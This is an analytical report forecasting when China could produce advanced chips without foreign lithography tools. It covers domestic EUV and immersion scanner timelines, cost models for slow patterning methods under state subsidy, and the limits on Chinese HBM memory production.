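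A sanctioned state might have persisted where these companies stopped. Intel could switch to immersion lithography and IBM could buy better scanners, but China cannot buy EUV scanners. However, such a state would still have needed accurate full-size masks and stronger beams.

### Why these cases make a poor average

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one they want to predict. The three technologies in the first table that reached volume production took about 14 years on average, though none took close to 14. That average excludes the four technologies that never reached volume production.

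The chance that a technology arrives by a given date is

chance by that date = chance of ever succeeding × chance of arriving by then if it succeeds

Suppose a new method has a one-in-three chance of ever working in production, and half of successful methods arrive within 14 years. The chance that the method arrives within 14 years is then one in six. A forecaster who counted only successes would estimate one in two.

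The right reference class also depends on the route. Nanoimprint for logic and fast direct write belong with the unproven technologies. A Chinese EUV machine would copy something that works, so the failure of ion projection is weak evidence about its chances. But the attempt could still fail. Canon and Nikon had decades of experience with scanners when they tried to develop EUV machines, yet Canon gave up by 2009 and Nikon in 2011 because of delays and rising costs.

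China's record is worse than ASML's. SMEE built a prototype 90 nm scanner in 2011 but has never sold it commercially, according to AI Futures Project. SMEE's earlier 248 nm machine brought in about $50 million before the company discontinued it. During that time, though, Chinese fabs could buy better machines from ASML.

### The June 2026 forecast

In June 2026, AI Futures Project and The Substrate (a website, not the X-ray start-up) published the most detailed public forecast. It estimates when Chinese immersion scanners that can make 7 nm chips and Chinese EUV scanners that can make 5 nm chips will each reach large-scale commercial use.

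The forecast uses two methods. The industry method measures how long the world industry took to develop a technology and adds that to the year China started. The product method matches China's best machine to an old ASML model and adds the time ASML took from there. AI Futures Project gives these dates:

| Milestone | Method | Past interval | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Industry, early | 1988–2018 (30 years) | 2002, SMEE's founding | 2032 |
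| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Industry, late | 1991–2018 (27 years) | 2011, SMEE's 248 nm scanner | 2038 |
| Immersion DUV, 7 nm | Product | 8 or 11 years from 2007 | 2025 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Industry, early | 1997–2020 (23 years) | 2015, the Made in China 2025 plan | 2038 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Industry, late | 1997–2020 (23 years) | 2021, when serious efforts began | 2044 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Product | 12 or 14 years to 2020 | 2025 | 2037–2039 |

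Based on these results, AI Futures Project gives starting estimates of the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, to be adjusted for differences between China's position and ASML's.

The industry method probably overstates how long DUV needed. TSMC began making 7 nm chips in 2018 partly because customers wanted them then. Nobody was trying to make them in 2008, so the 30 years include time before there was a market for them.

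The product method for EUV may give too early a date for China because it treats the Shenzhen prototype as equivalent to the machines ASML shipped in 2006–2008. Those machines were already running at research centres, and one made the first EUV test chips in 2008. The Shenzhen machine had reportedly not exposed a wafer by August 2026. If it takes until 2028 to match ASML's machines of 2006, the same method gives 2042.

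UBS reaches a similar date from different evidence. It cites a surge in Chinese patents and places China about where ASML was in 2004, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). ASML's immersion machines entered production two years later, which fits UBS's forecast of two to five years for Chinese ones. EUV took 15 years from 2004, which would mean about 2041 for China. But patents are weak evidence of working machines, so the agreement may be partly luck.

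### What counts as commercial

Forecasters can agree on how fast China is progressing and still give dates more than ten years apart. The next table assumes that the 2025 Shenzhen prototype matched ASML's 2006 machines and that China then progresses at ASML's pace.

| EUV milestone | ASML | China at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| First test chips | 2008 | 2027 |
| First machine at a chipmaker | 2010 | 2029 |
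| First machine sold as a production system | 2013 | 2032 |
| First high-volume model shipped | 2017 | 2036 |
| First products on sale | 2019 | 2038 |
| 5 nm chips in volume | 2020 | 2039 |

Even the start of volume production is open to interpretation. For EUV, ASML's account of its business strategy gives 2018, while ASML's *History* gives the beginning of 2020.

In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV machines and fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. Compared with AI Futures Project's forecast, his EUV forecast is less optimistic than it sounds, because ASML's machines were pre-commercial for 13 years. A Chinese machine at that stage in 2030 would be consistent with volume production in the late 2030s, as would the Chinese government's goal of working chips by 2028. How much the two DUV forecasts differ depends on whether Patel means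 scanners for 28 nm or 7 nm chips.

Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China could demonstrate EUV once but is unlikely to have a machine for volume manufacturing within a decade, according to Lokmat Times' *China's EUV ambitions unlikely to materialize this decade*.

In 2024 ASML's chief executive said that China was 10 to 15 years behind. This could mean that China needs that long to reach ASML's 2024 position, in which case it would do so in 2034–2039. It could also mean that China in 2024 was where ASML had been in 2009–2014. ASML was then 6 to 11 years from 5 nm production, so at the same pace China would reach 5 nm production in 2030–2035.

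Group forecasts have similar problems. In 2021 CSET asked seven experts when China would develop an internationally competitive photolithography industry, but a country could make all the scanners it needs without being competitive abroad. AI Futures Project finds that answers to the questions on two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, are sensitive to wording. None of the three sources gives a date that analysts can compare directly with the forecasts above.

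Some predictions have already failed. In March 2025, Chinese media reported claims that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, no primary source confirmed them.

In an article about the five-year plan that runs to 2030, prominent Chinese academics and executives suggested the more modest goals of stable domestic production at 14 nm and trial operation of a fully domestic 7 nm line. AI Futures Project thinks this would put Chinese scanners for 7 nm into large-scale use in the early 2030s, near the start of its range.

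### What could shorten the path

China's main advantage is that it already knows which methods work. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin, and China can skip that step. Published research describes the basic design of an EUV machine, and AI Futures Project reports that Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times.

Hired engineers bring knowledge that documents leave out. The experts in CSET's survey rated skilled people as China's most important need for building chipmaking equipment, about as important as the combination of investment, access to blueprints, and access to machines that engineers could examine. In an earlier case, SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, came from TSMC and Samsung with a team of engineers, and they helped turn SMIC into a global competitor.

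State coordination can also help beyond providing money. ASML's suppliers had to decide whether EUV would be profitable, whereas Chinese suppliers know that the government wants it. Huawei coordinates much of the work, but American Affairs reports that other Chinese firms are wary of Huawei's growing dominance, which could make them reluctant to share what they learn.

AI could speed up the research, since EUV machines depend on millions of lines of code and on detailed simulations. But it would have less effect on polishing mirrors or waiting for test wafers. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the project takes

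new time = old time × (1 − s + s/k)

If AI made half of the work five times faster, ASML's 14 years from demonstration machines to 5 nm production would shrink to 8.4. If AI sped up only a quarter of the work by the same factor, the time would be 11.2 years. These shares are guesses, but they show why physical experiments set a limit. If AI couldn't speed up half of the work, the total would be at least seven years, however fast the rest became.

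### What could lengthen it

ASML started with better suppliers than Chinese toolmakers have. Zeiss led the world in optics and TRUMPF in lasers before either worked on EUV, while many Chinese suppliers grew out of university projects. ASML also bars its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else.

Chinese toolmakers also lack demanding customers. An EUV machine improves when a fab runs wafers through it every day and reports what goes wrong. TrendForce (2025) considers this production data, along with the supply chain, a greater barrier than copying the equipment. TSMC's head of EUV described TSMC and ASML as "one team". By contrast, a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to use a domestic lithography machine in its fab.

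SMIC has tested a domestic immersion scanner, and tighter controls would push fabs to use more domestic scanners. But SMIC has less experience making advanced chips than TSMC, and its low yields make it harder to tell whether the scanner or another step caused a defect. Controls on other equipment could also leave SMIC without the tools to test an EUV machine properly.

Knowing the design probably saves China several years, but weak suppliers and inexperienced customers probably delay it by about as long. The late 2030s therefore remain a reasonable central estimate for EUV. The date could be much earlier, most likely because of AI, or much later, most likely because of optics.

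### A range for each route

The ranges below are judgements, not calculations. They apply to AI-grade logic made in China without new help from ASML, Canon or other foreign toolmakers. The middle two columns assume that the route succeeds.

| Route | Small strategic production | Volume at high cost | Chance of volume by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic immersion scanners | 2029–2033 | 2031–2037 | About 80% |
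| Domestic EUV scanners | 2030–2035 | 2034–2043 | About 50% |
| Self-assembly on a few layers | 2029–2034 | 2033–2040 | About 20% |
| Nanoimprint on a few layers | 2031–2037 | 2035–2045 | About 10% |
| Electron-beam cuts | 2032–2038 | After 2038 | Under 5% |
| Full direct write | 2033–2040 | No useful estimate | Under 2% |
| Accelerator light source or X-rays | After 2035 | After 2040 | Under 5% |

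Like immersion, self-assembly adds a step to a process that uses fabs' existing scanners and masks, but its defects have to fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Canon took most of a decade to reduce imprint defects about a hundredfold. Progress at a similar pace would bring self-assembly to production in the mid-2030s.

Prinano delivered its first semiconductor nanoimprint machine in 2025, eight years after Canon delivered one to Toshiba Memory. No one has yet announced a volume product made with Canon's machines, even in memory, which tolerates more defects than logic. If Prinano progressed at Canon's pace, the same would be true of its machines in 2034. Prinano could learn from Canon's published work, but it would need a domestic supplier of templates.

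Electron-beam lithography could supply a small military programme sooner than it could reach volume production, because one or two machines might be enough. Volume production would need dozens of machines to pattern only the cuts, and far more to pattern whole layers. MAPPER took 18 years to reach one wafer an hour, at a much coarser resolution.

An accelerator would replace only the tin source, so it is unlikely to bring volume production earlier unless that source is what is delaying the Shenzhen machine. X-rays would probably take at least as long, because China would first have to work out Substrate's undisclosed method.

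## Can a state that accepts high costs make these routes work?

Electron-beam writers are too slow for a commercial chipmaker to use in volume production, but a state could buy hundreds of them and absorb the cost of scrapping most of the chips. Money can make up for slow tools, low yields and expensive masks, but it helps much less with poor overlay, missing suppliers, a shortage of skilled staff or the years that engineers need to learn a process.

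### The cost of a good die

A chipmaker pays for the whole wafer, so the working dies have to cover the cost of the failed ones:

cost per good die = wafer cost / (dies per wafer × yield)

Suppose a wafer costs TSMC $10,000 and SMIC $14,500, and each wafer holds 80 large dies. TSMC pays $156 per good die at a yield of 80%, while SMIC pays $906 at 20%. The table shows how SMIC's cost per good die would change if a new patterning method made its wafers more expensive or changed its yield.

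| Wafer cost | 80% yield | 20% yield | 5% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14,500 | $227 | $906 | $3,625 |
| $50,000 | $781 | $3,125 | $12,500 |
| $100,000 | $1,563 | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Each of Huawei's AI processors has two logic dies. At an assumed price of $20,000 per processor, two dies at $906 each account for 9% of the price. If wafers cost $50,000, the dies would account for 31%. A state that badly wanted the processors could therefore accept wafers several times as expensive as SMIC's are now.

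Mask costs matter even less in volume production. A $15 million mask set would add about $9 to the cost of each of the 1.6 million logic dies that Huawei wants in 2026, compared with $1,500 per die in a run of 10,000. Imprint templates wear out, so their total cost grows with output. If each copy cost $10,000, the 10,000 to 40,000 templates that Huawei's dies might need would add about $60 to $250 per die.

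### Buying enough electron-beam writers

The number of machines that a slow method needs is

tools = wafers per year × layers × hours per layer / hours each tool runs per year

Huawei's 1.6 million dies require 100,000 wafers a year at 80 dies per wafer and a 20% yield. If electron beams write 15 layers on each wafer, each layer takes an hour, and each tool runs for 8,000 hours a year, the fab needs about 190 electron-beam tools. If each layer takes ten hours, it needs about 1,900.

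Ten hours per wafer is closer to what engineers have achieved. MAPPER's machine processed a wafer an hour, but only at 28 nm-class resolution. A 1 µA beam would need nearly ten hours to write a layer whose pattern covers half the wafer.

Nobody sells a machine that can write such fine layers in an hour, so the $20 million price in the next table is a guess. It is slightly more than the $16 million that James reports for a government order of one SMEE scanner with a resolution of 110 nm, and well below the price of an ASML immersion scanner. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that China paid $5–7 billion for about 90 ASML immersion scanners in 2024, or $55–78 million each.

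The table also assumes that each tool lasts five years, draws 100 kW at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, and needs five staff across all shifts at $100,000 each. A tool then costs $4 million a year to replace, $500,000 to staff and $80,000 to power.

| Case | Tools | Purchase cost | Added cost per good die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, 1 hour each, 20% yield | 190 | $3.8 billion | $540 |
| The same, but 6 minutes per layer | 19 | $0.4 billion | $54 |
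| The same, but only 5 layers | 63 | $1.3 billion | $180 |
| The same, but 5% yield | 750 | $15 billion | $2,100 |
| The same, but 10 hours per layer | 1,900 | $38 billion | $5,400 |
| 10 hours per layer and 5% yield | 7,500 | $150 billion | $21,500 |

Power and staff costs hardly affect the added cost per die. Even 1,900 tools would draw only 190 MW, about as much as a large data centre, and need 9,500 staff. Most of the added cost comes from buying the tools, so doubling their price would nearly double it.

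At one hour per layer, a state could easily subsidize the extra $540 per die. At ten hours, the extra cost would be nearly $11,000 for a two-die processor, which a determined state might still pay. But someone would have to build 1,900 machines. ASML sold 535 systems in 2025, including measurement and inspection machines, so 1,900 machines would be about three and a half years of its output.

A small military programme avoids most of this problem. Even at ten hours per layer, making 10,000 dies a year would take 625 wafers and about 12 tools, which would cost about $240 million. If engineers could make the writers accurate enough, slow writing would not prevent production on this scale.

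### Where money stops helping

A fab can compensate for a low yield by starting more wafers, but if the yield is very low, it won't have the capacity to process them all. Suppose SMIC imprinted 20 layers at Canon's worst measured defect density, and all the other steps together had a 20% yield. Only 2.7% of the dies that survived the other steps would also survive the imprinting, so the overall yield would be 0.54%. Making Huawei's 1.6 million dies would then take 3.7 million wafers a year, or about 310,000 a month. That is about five times the 60,000 a month that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach in 2026, so a subsidy for the wafers would not be enough unless China also had the fabs to process them.

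Buying more tools does not reduce overlay error, because each new tool misplaces the pattern by about as much as the last. Suppose a layer fails wherever the overlay error exceeds 1.5 nm, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 nm, roughly what Canon's average mix-and-match figure of 2.4 nm implies. The layer then fails in about 6% of places. If a die has 100 regions with independent errors, only 0.2% of dies survive one such layer, and about four in a million survive two. A state can fund research into better alignment, but until that research succeeds, extra machines will mostly produce defective dies.

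Missing suppliers are also hard to replace quickly. The Straits Times reports that Aishengna, which makes China's immersion scanners, has registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion). Even so, late parts from Japan limit its output. Chinese firms hold less than 1% of the market for immersion resist (James 2026, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*), even though one of them, Nata, can make 50 tonnes a year. This suggests that getting fabs to use a new resist is harder than building a plant to make it.

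ASML had the same difficulty with suppliers even after EUV succeeded. In 2022 it wanted to raise production from 40 EUV systems a year to about 60. It could hire people and build cleanrooms, but its main difficulty was getting suppliers to expand, according to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history that ASML published.

Learning to use a new lithography machine also takes time. Nine years passed between the first delivery of an EUV machine to a chipmaker and the first products. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, told Hofman that the machine was at first too slow to be affordable, and that chipmakers then needed one or two process generations to learn how to use it fully. They had to adjust their masks, resists and design software together, since a change in one affected the others. Benschop had once predicted volume production in 2006, 13 years before it happened.

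China can pay engineers well, but few people have built an EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses starting at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000). A research institute in Changchun also advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates. A thousand bonuses of $700,000 would cost $700 million, which is little compared with China's chip funds. But ASML limits access to EUV information even among its own employees, so there may not be a thousand suitable people to hire.

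None of these limits has to be permanent. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that a powerful, reliable and clean Chinese light source was "technically feasible" and "just a question of timeline". Spending more money makes China more likely to succeed eventually, but has less effect on when.

### What ASML and China have spent

China's chip funds are large compared with what EUV cost to develop, although the available figures do not measure the same things.

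| Spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ASML research, 2015–2019 | €7.0 billion | All ASML products |
| ASML research, 2025 | €4.7 billion | All ASML products |
| Customers' contributions to ASML, five years from 2012 | €1.38 billion | Next-generation lithography, notably EUV |
| China's Big Fund, third phase | $47.5 billion | The whole chip industry |
| Aishengna's registered capital | About $1 billion | Immersion scanners |
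| China Life's planned fund, 2026 | $737 million | Semiconductors |
| Chip companies' "patient capital" fund, 2026 | $577 million | Advanced technology, including chips |

ASML spent €7.0 billion on research from 2015 to 2019, including €2.0 billion in 2019. That total includes work on DUV, so it is an upper limit on what ASML spent on EUV research in those years. It excludes suppliers' own spending and all spending before 2015.

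Customers paid for part of EUV's development. ASML (2012) said that Intel, TSMC and Samsung would contribute €1.38 billion to its research. The three also agreed to buy 23% of the company for €3.85 billion, but ASML returned that money to its other shareholders. Adding the two sums would therefore greatly overstate how much the customers paid to develop EUV.

The third phase of the Big Fund, China's main state investor in chips, is roughly six times ASML's research budget for 2015–2019, but it has to support factories, memory, materials and design software as well as lithography. For comparison, China spent $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 alone, according to James. The fund also holds large stakes in established chipmakers. A buyout in June 2026 made it SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

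Newer funds are much smaller. China Life, a state-owned insurer, plans to set up a chip fund, according to Feng (2026) in *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*. Another fund, worth $577 million, comes from a group of chip companies, according to Cao (2026) in *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*.

Published figures probably exclude much of Huawei's spending. CSIS says its data on Chinese toolmakers' research leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries. SiCarrier, a toolmaker widely linked to Huawei, reportedly was worth 65 billion yuan ($9.6 billion) in September 2025 and had more than 10 billion yuan in orders. Huawei denies any affiliation with it.

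Huawei also coordinates the work by investing in lithography suppliers and helping them place their machines in fabs, including SMIC's, according to a Financial Times report that Stanciuc summarizes. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, calls this "a project management role" and says a prototype achieves nothing until thousands of suppliers and customers act together. Since the end of 2025, the state has also required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers. This could improve Chinese scanners more than another subsidy would, because their makers lack demanding customers.

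China's record since 2015 suggests that money helps but doesn't keep lithography on schedule. According to CSIS, that year's national roadmap set goals for Chinese firms to supply half the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, make immersion scanners before 2025 and make EUV machines before 2030. They missed the first goal by a wide margin, since SMEE has sold almost no 90 nm scanners. They began making immersion scanners in 2026, only a year or two late, but those machines are still in testing.

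State money has achieved much more in etching and deposition. CSIS concludes that the complexity of each market and technology explains China's progress better than export controls do. It also suggests, as one plausible reading of the data, that by 2022 China's toolmakers could hardly have used more investment productively. Fabs seem to have had a similar problem. In 2024 the heads of ASML and another toolmaker, ASM, said Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" the equipment they had already bought.

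### Better uses for the same money

The Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank, argues that Western assessments underestimated how much inefficiency a state-directed economy can absorb for strategic ends. The cost of a good die supports this argument, most strongly for a domestic EUV scanner. Suppose China built scanners that each cost $1 billion, four times the price Reuters gives for one of ASML's, and printed only 33 wafers an hour, the speed a 100 W source might allow. Eight of them could print 20 layers on each of 100,000 wafers a year. Spread over five years, their purchase price would add $1,000 to the cost of each good die. A state without access to ASML's scanners would probably buy them anyway, though a commercial chipmaker never would.

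However, cost per die leaves out the other chips a wafer could have been used to make. At the illustrative 0.26 defects per cm², an advanced SMIC wafer gives about 14 large AI dies, enough for seven processors. The same wafer could give about 320 phone processors of 1.4 cm² each. SMIC's factories are nearly full, and the state cannot quickly add advanced capacity even with more subsidies, so a method that wastes wafers leaves fewer for phones, telecoms equipment or other firms' AI chips.

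Patterning the same layers with older scanners would also cost much less. Fifteen layers with four exposures each, on 100,000 wafers, require 6 million passes. Five ASML immersion scanners running at half their theoretical speed could make those passes and would cost about $280–390 million to buy, compared with $3.8 billion for the 190 electron-beam writers. This comparison leaves out the etching and deposition tools that multipatterning requires, but those would have to cost more than $3 billion to make the scanners the more expensive option.

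Packaging also competes for the money. *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China's largest toolmakers are investing in hybrid bonding, which joins stacked chips through tiny copper contacts instead of solder. Analysts told Hsiao that denser stacking is one of the few ways left for China to narrow the performance gap. Huawei is spending on stacking too. *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes a design approach that spreads a circuit over more than one layer to shorten its wires. Stacking can use wafers that SMIC already knows how to make, though it does not make SMIC's transistors smaller.

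A ban on new scanner sales would not by itself make slow alternatives worthwhile for volume production, because China already has several hundred immersion machines and would need only a few of them for this work. The alternatives would become more attractive if many of those machines stopped working, or if SMIC needed patterns too fine for multipatterning to produce at a usable yield. Even then, they would face overlay and defect limits that extra spending cannot quickly remove.

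## Could alternative patterning ease the shortage of AI memory?

Huawei's shortage of memory is worse than its shortage of logic dies. Epoch AI estimates that China makes enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million AI processors that Huawei will produce in 2026. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and most of the rest will use stockpiled foreign HBM, which Epoch expects to run out this year. Memory chips look like the most promising use for nanoimprint and self-assembly because they tolerate defects better than processors do, but fine patterning is only one part of making HBM.

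### Why AI processors need HBM

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read the model's weights from memory. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that the speed of this process usually depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory delivers each second, rather than on how fast the processor can calculate.

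Suppose a model's weights take up 80 GB. The version of Huawei's Ascend 950 with HBM can read 4 TB a second, so it can read the weights 50 times a second. The version with slower memory can read 1.6 TB a second, or the weights 20 times. Epoch thinks Huawei therefore designed the slower version for processing users' prompts, which takes more calculation for each byte read.

HBM gets its bandwidth from a very wide connection. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, a stack of HBM3E, the generation in most of today's AI processors, has a 1,024-bit interface that carries up to 9.6 billion bits a second on each line. That is about 1,230 GB a second across all 1,024 lines. An ordinary memory module has 64 data lines. A circuit board has no room for over a thousand, so chipmakers put the memory right beside the processor, on a base with much denser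 wiring. Space there is scarce, so they stack the memory dies to fit enough in.

### How a stack is made

The dies are DRAM, the usual working memory of computers, which stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. Making a stack takes five main steps:

1. A fab makes the DRAM cells and the circuits that control them.
2. It etches deep holes into the wafer and fills them with metal. These through-silicon vias (TSVs) will carry power and data up the stack.
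3. It forms solder bumps on the front of the wafer, attaches the wafer to a carrier, grinds the back away until the TSVs appear, and adds bumps there too.
4. A packaging line cuts out the dies and stacks 8 or 12 of them on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor.
5. The line bonds the dies together. Samsung and the American firm Micron place a film between the dies, then heat and press each one in turn. SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, melts all the bumps at once and fills the gaps with epoxy. This is faster and carries heat away better, but the dies warp more easily.

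A 12-high HBM3E stack can be at most 720 micrometres tall, less than the thickness of one untreated wafer. That leaves an average of about 55 micrometres for each of its 13 dies, including the bumps.

The table combines figures from Patel and colleagues, Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, and Wang, in *Mapping China's HBM Advances*.

| Part or step | Typical size | Needs fine patterning? |
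|---|---|---|
| DRAM cells | 13–17 nm class | Yes |
| TSVs | 3–5 micrometres wide | No |
| Bumps | About 40 micrometres apart | No |
| Bonding | Aligned to a few micrometres or better | No |
| Base die | A DRAM process, or 12 nm or finer logic from HBM4 onwards | Sometimes |

A TSV is about 100 times as wide as the narrowest line that a DUV immersion scanner prints in one exposure. Imprint, electron beams and self-assembly therefore would not help with TSVs, bumps or bonding. They could help only with the DRAM dies and perhaps the base die.

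### Why memory can live with more defects

Most of a DRAM die is an array of identical cells, made from parallel lines and regular grids of holes. Self-assembly produces these patterns. Memory also has fewer layers of wiring than a processor. In 3D NAND, the flash memory used for storage, a single etch cuts holes through many stacked layers, so a 176-layer chip does not need 176 fine patterns.

Memory designers also include spare rows and columns of cells. If a test finds a bad cell, the manufacturer disconnects its row and assigns the row's address to a spare. But the spares cannot replace the control circuits around the array.

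Suppose a 1 cm² die is 80% cells and 20% control circuits, and has enough spares to fix ten defects. A defect in the control circuits still ruins it. The die then has a yield of

Y = exp(−0.2 × D) × (chance of ten or fewer defects among the cells)

where D is the number of defects per cm². The table counts only the defects from one layer made by the new method.

| Defects per cm² | Where the figure comes from | Yield without spares | Yield with spares |
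|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Self-assembly today | Under 0.01% | 11% |
| 1 | Industry's limit for self-assembly | 37% | 82% |
| 0.03 | Canon's worst imprint reading | 97% | 99% |

Imprint's random defects would therefore hardly matter in a memory layer, while self-assembly would still need about a tenfold improvement.

Spare rows also let imprint templates stay in use longer. A memory template prints several dies at once, and a template defect among the cells uses up a spare row in one of those dies with each print. The same defect would ruin a large processor. Canon's template life of 2,000 wafers could therefore be acceptable for memory.

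### Trials at memory makers

Memory makers have been testing imprint since Canon delivered its machine to Toshiba Memory's Yokkaichi plant in 2017.

| Company | Type of memory | What is public | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kioxia (formerly Toshiba Memory) | NAND | Delivery in 2017, and conference talks on defects and particles | No volume product announced |
| SK Hynix | 3D NAND | A report that it has the machine for tests and research | No results published |
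| Micron | DRAM | A plan to cut the cost of some layers, and a joint study of imprinted holes | No volume product announced |

The SK Hynix report and Micron's plan come from 虎嗅网, which concludes that leading memory makers have already shown that imprint is feasible. But Koch and Patel found that Kioxia and Micron raised the same complaints about defects and templates at conferences year after year. The two firms also suggested that features below 20 nm would need double patterning on the template, because electron-beam writing leaves the edges too rough.

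Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that Canon's AI-based inspection software has cut the time to check a whole imprinted wafer from 80 hours to one hour, and the share of defects missed from 3% to 0.7%. But a four-station machine can imprint up to 100 wafers an hour, and at that rate one inspection tool could check only about one wafer in a hundred.

虎嗅网 also repeats a claim by CCID Consulting, a Chinese research firm, that Samsung used imprint to mass-produce 176-layer NAND in 2020. This is probably wrong. Samsung did not begin mass-producing 176-layer NAND until 2021, and the same article describes earlier use of imprint at Samsung and a few other firms as internal validation only. Koch and Patel name only Kioxia and Micron as testing Canon's machine. Neither Samsung nor Canon has announced such a product, although it would have been the first memory mass-produced by imprint, a goal Canon had been working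 towards.

Even if alternative patterning succeeded in NAND, it would do little to ease the HBM shortage, because HBM is made of DRAM. Micron's work is the most relevant of the three.

### How far DRAM can go without EUV

DRAM makers call their recent generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1α, 1β and 1γ, each a little denser than the last. Micron avoided EUV for longer than its rivals, and China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), could follow its example.

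| Node | HBM it suits | How Micron made it | CXMT's equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1z | Up to HBM3 | DUV | G4, most of its 2026 output |
| 1α | HBM3E | DUV, in 2021 | G5, its next process |
| 1β | HBM3E and HBM4 | DUV with quadruple patterning | – |
| 1γ | HBM4E | EUV on one layer | – |

Samsung and SK Hynix used EUV for their versions of 1α, yet Micron competed with them for two generations without it. This is strong evidence that DUV is good enough up to 1β. Whether CXMT can do the same is less certain. Wang, Xie and Patel agree in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (2026) that G5 is possible without EUV, but they expect it to be harder to design and manufacture, with lower yields.

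Zakaria says two kinds of contact are among the hardest features to make. One connects a memory cell's transistor to the wire that reads the cell, and the other connects the transistor to the capacitor. Each has to land on a tiny patch of silicon without touching the control wire buried next to it. Micron's one EUV layer at 1γ probably patterns one of these two kinds of contact.

Zakaria expects that making 1γ DRAM without EUV will be either impossible or possible only at a terrible yield. But the disadvantage seems smaller in the estimates he cites, in which EUV improves yield by about 3–5% and removes 20–30% of the process steps at advanced nodes. A subsidized chipmaker could bear the extra cost of working without EUV for one generation, though that cost would probably rise in the next.

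Imprint and self-assembly are well suited to a dense, regular grid of contacts, and CXMT might need to replace EUV on only one layer. The main difficulty is alignment. If the half-pitch at 1γ is about 12 nm, the usual DRAM rule of 15–20% of half-pitch allows an overlay error of 1.8–2.4 nm. Canon's imprint overlay error averages 2.4 nm, the top of that range. Self-assembled holes have placement errors of 2.2–3.2 nm before the scanner's own error is added. Both methods are still closer to meeting the requirements of DRAM than those of a large processor.

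The base die could also hold China back from HBM4 onwards. SK Hynix and Samsung make theirs on logic processes, which lets each connection run at at least 10 billion bits a second. Micron kept using a DRAM process for HBM4 and reached about 9 billion. Zakaria estimates that CXMT would lose about 10% of its bandwidth if it did the same. CXMT could instead use a 12 nm logic base die, which SMIC should be able to make without EUV. For HBM4E, Micron is switching to an advanced logic process at TSMC, but Zakaria doubts that TSMC would accept CXMT as a customer.

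### What limits Chinese HBM now

A patterning method that only let CXMT make more DRAM would not produce more HBM, because CXMT does not lack DRAM wafers. Wang and colleagues expect it to have capacity for about 350,000 a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000, but to use only about 30,000 of them for HBM. Ordinary DRAM is more profitable at the moment and provides more than three times as many bits per wafer. A government order to switch wafers to HBM would have more effect. Wang and colleagues forecast 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028, partly because they expect government pressure to switch.

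Converting DRAM capacity to HBM takes extra tools for making TSVs, and Patel and colleagues call these tools the main bottleneck. China seems fairly well placed here. AMEC advertises an etching machine that makes TSVs as narrow as 1 micrometre, well below the 3–5 micrometres that HBM uses. Chinese firms are also developing bonding machines, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* found no indication of how close the new tools were to mass production.

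Low yield is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's dies for 8-high HBM3 work, and that 70% of the stacks survive packaging. So

overall yield = 0.35 × 0.70 = about 25%

Stacking gets harder with height because every bond has to succeed. If all the packaging losses came from the eight bonds, each bond would succeed 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of 12-high stacks would survive, and the overall yield would fall to about 21%.

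CXMT appears to lose more output to bad dies than to faulty stacking, judging by figures from Wang and colleagues, who nevertheless call stacking the major obstacle. Perfect stacking would raise CXMT's output by 43%, while doubling the die yield to 70% would double it. Patel and colleagues also think that HBM makers in general lose more at the die stage than in stacking.

Patterning only partly explains those bad dies, since CXMT gets much better yields for ordinary DRAM on the same G4 process. HBM3 dies are three or four times as large as ordinary ones, according to Tom's Hardware. If 80% of ordinary dies work, the simple yield model gives 51% for a die three times the size and 41% for one four times the size. Size alone could therefore explain most of the drop to 35%. TSVs, heat and stricter performance requirements probably account for much of the rest. Zakaria mentions reports that CXMT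 is also struggling with a new insulating material in its transistors, a problem that has more to do with process experience than lithography.

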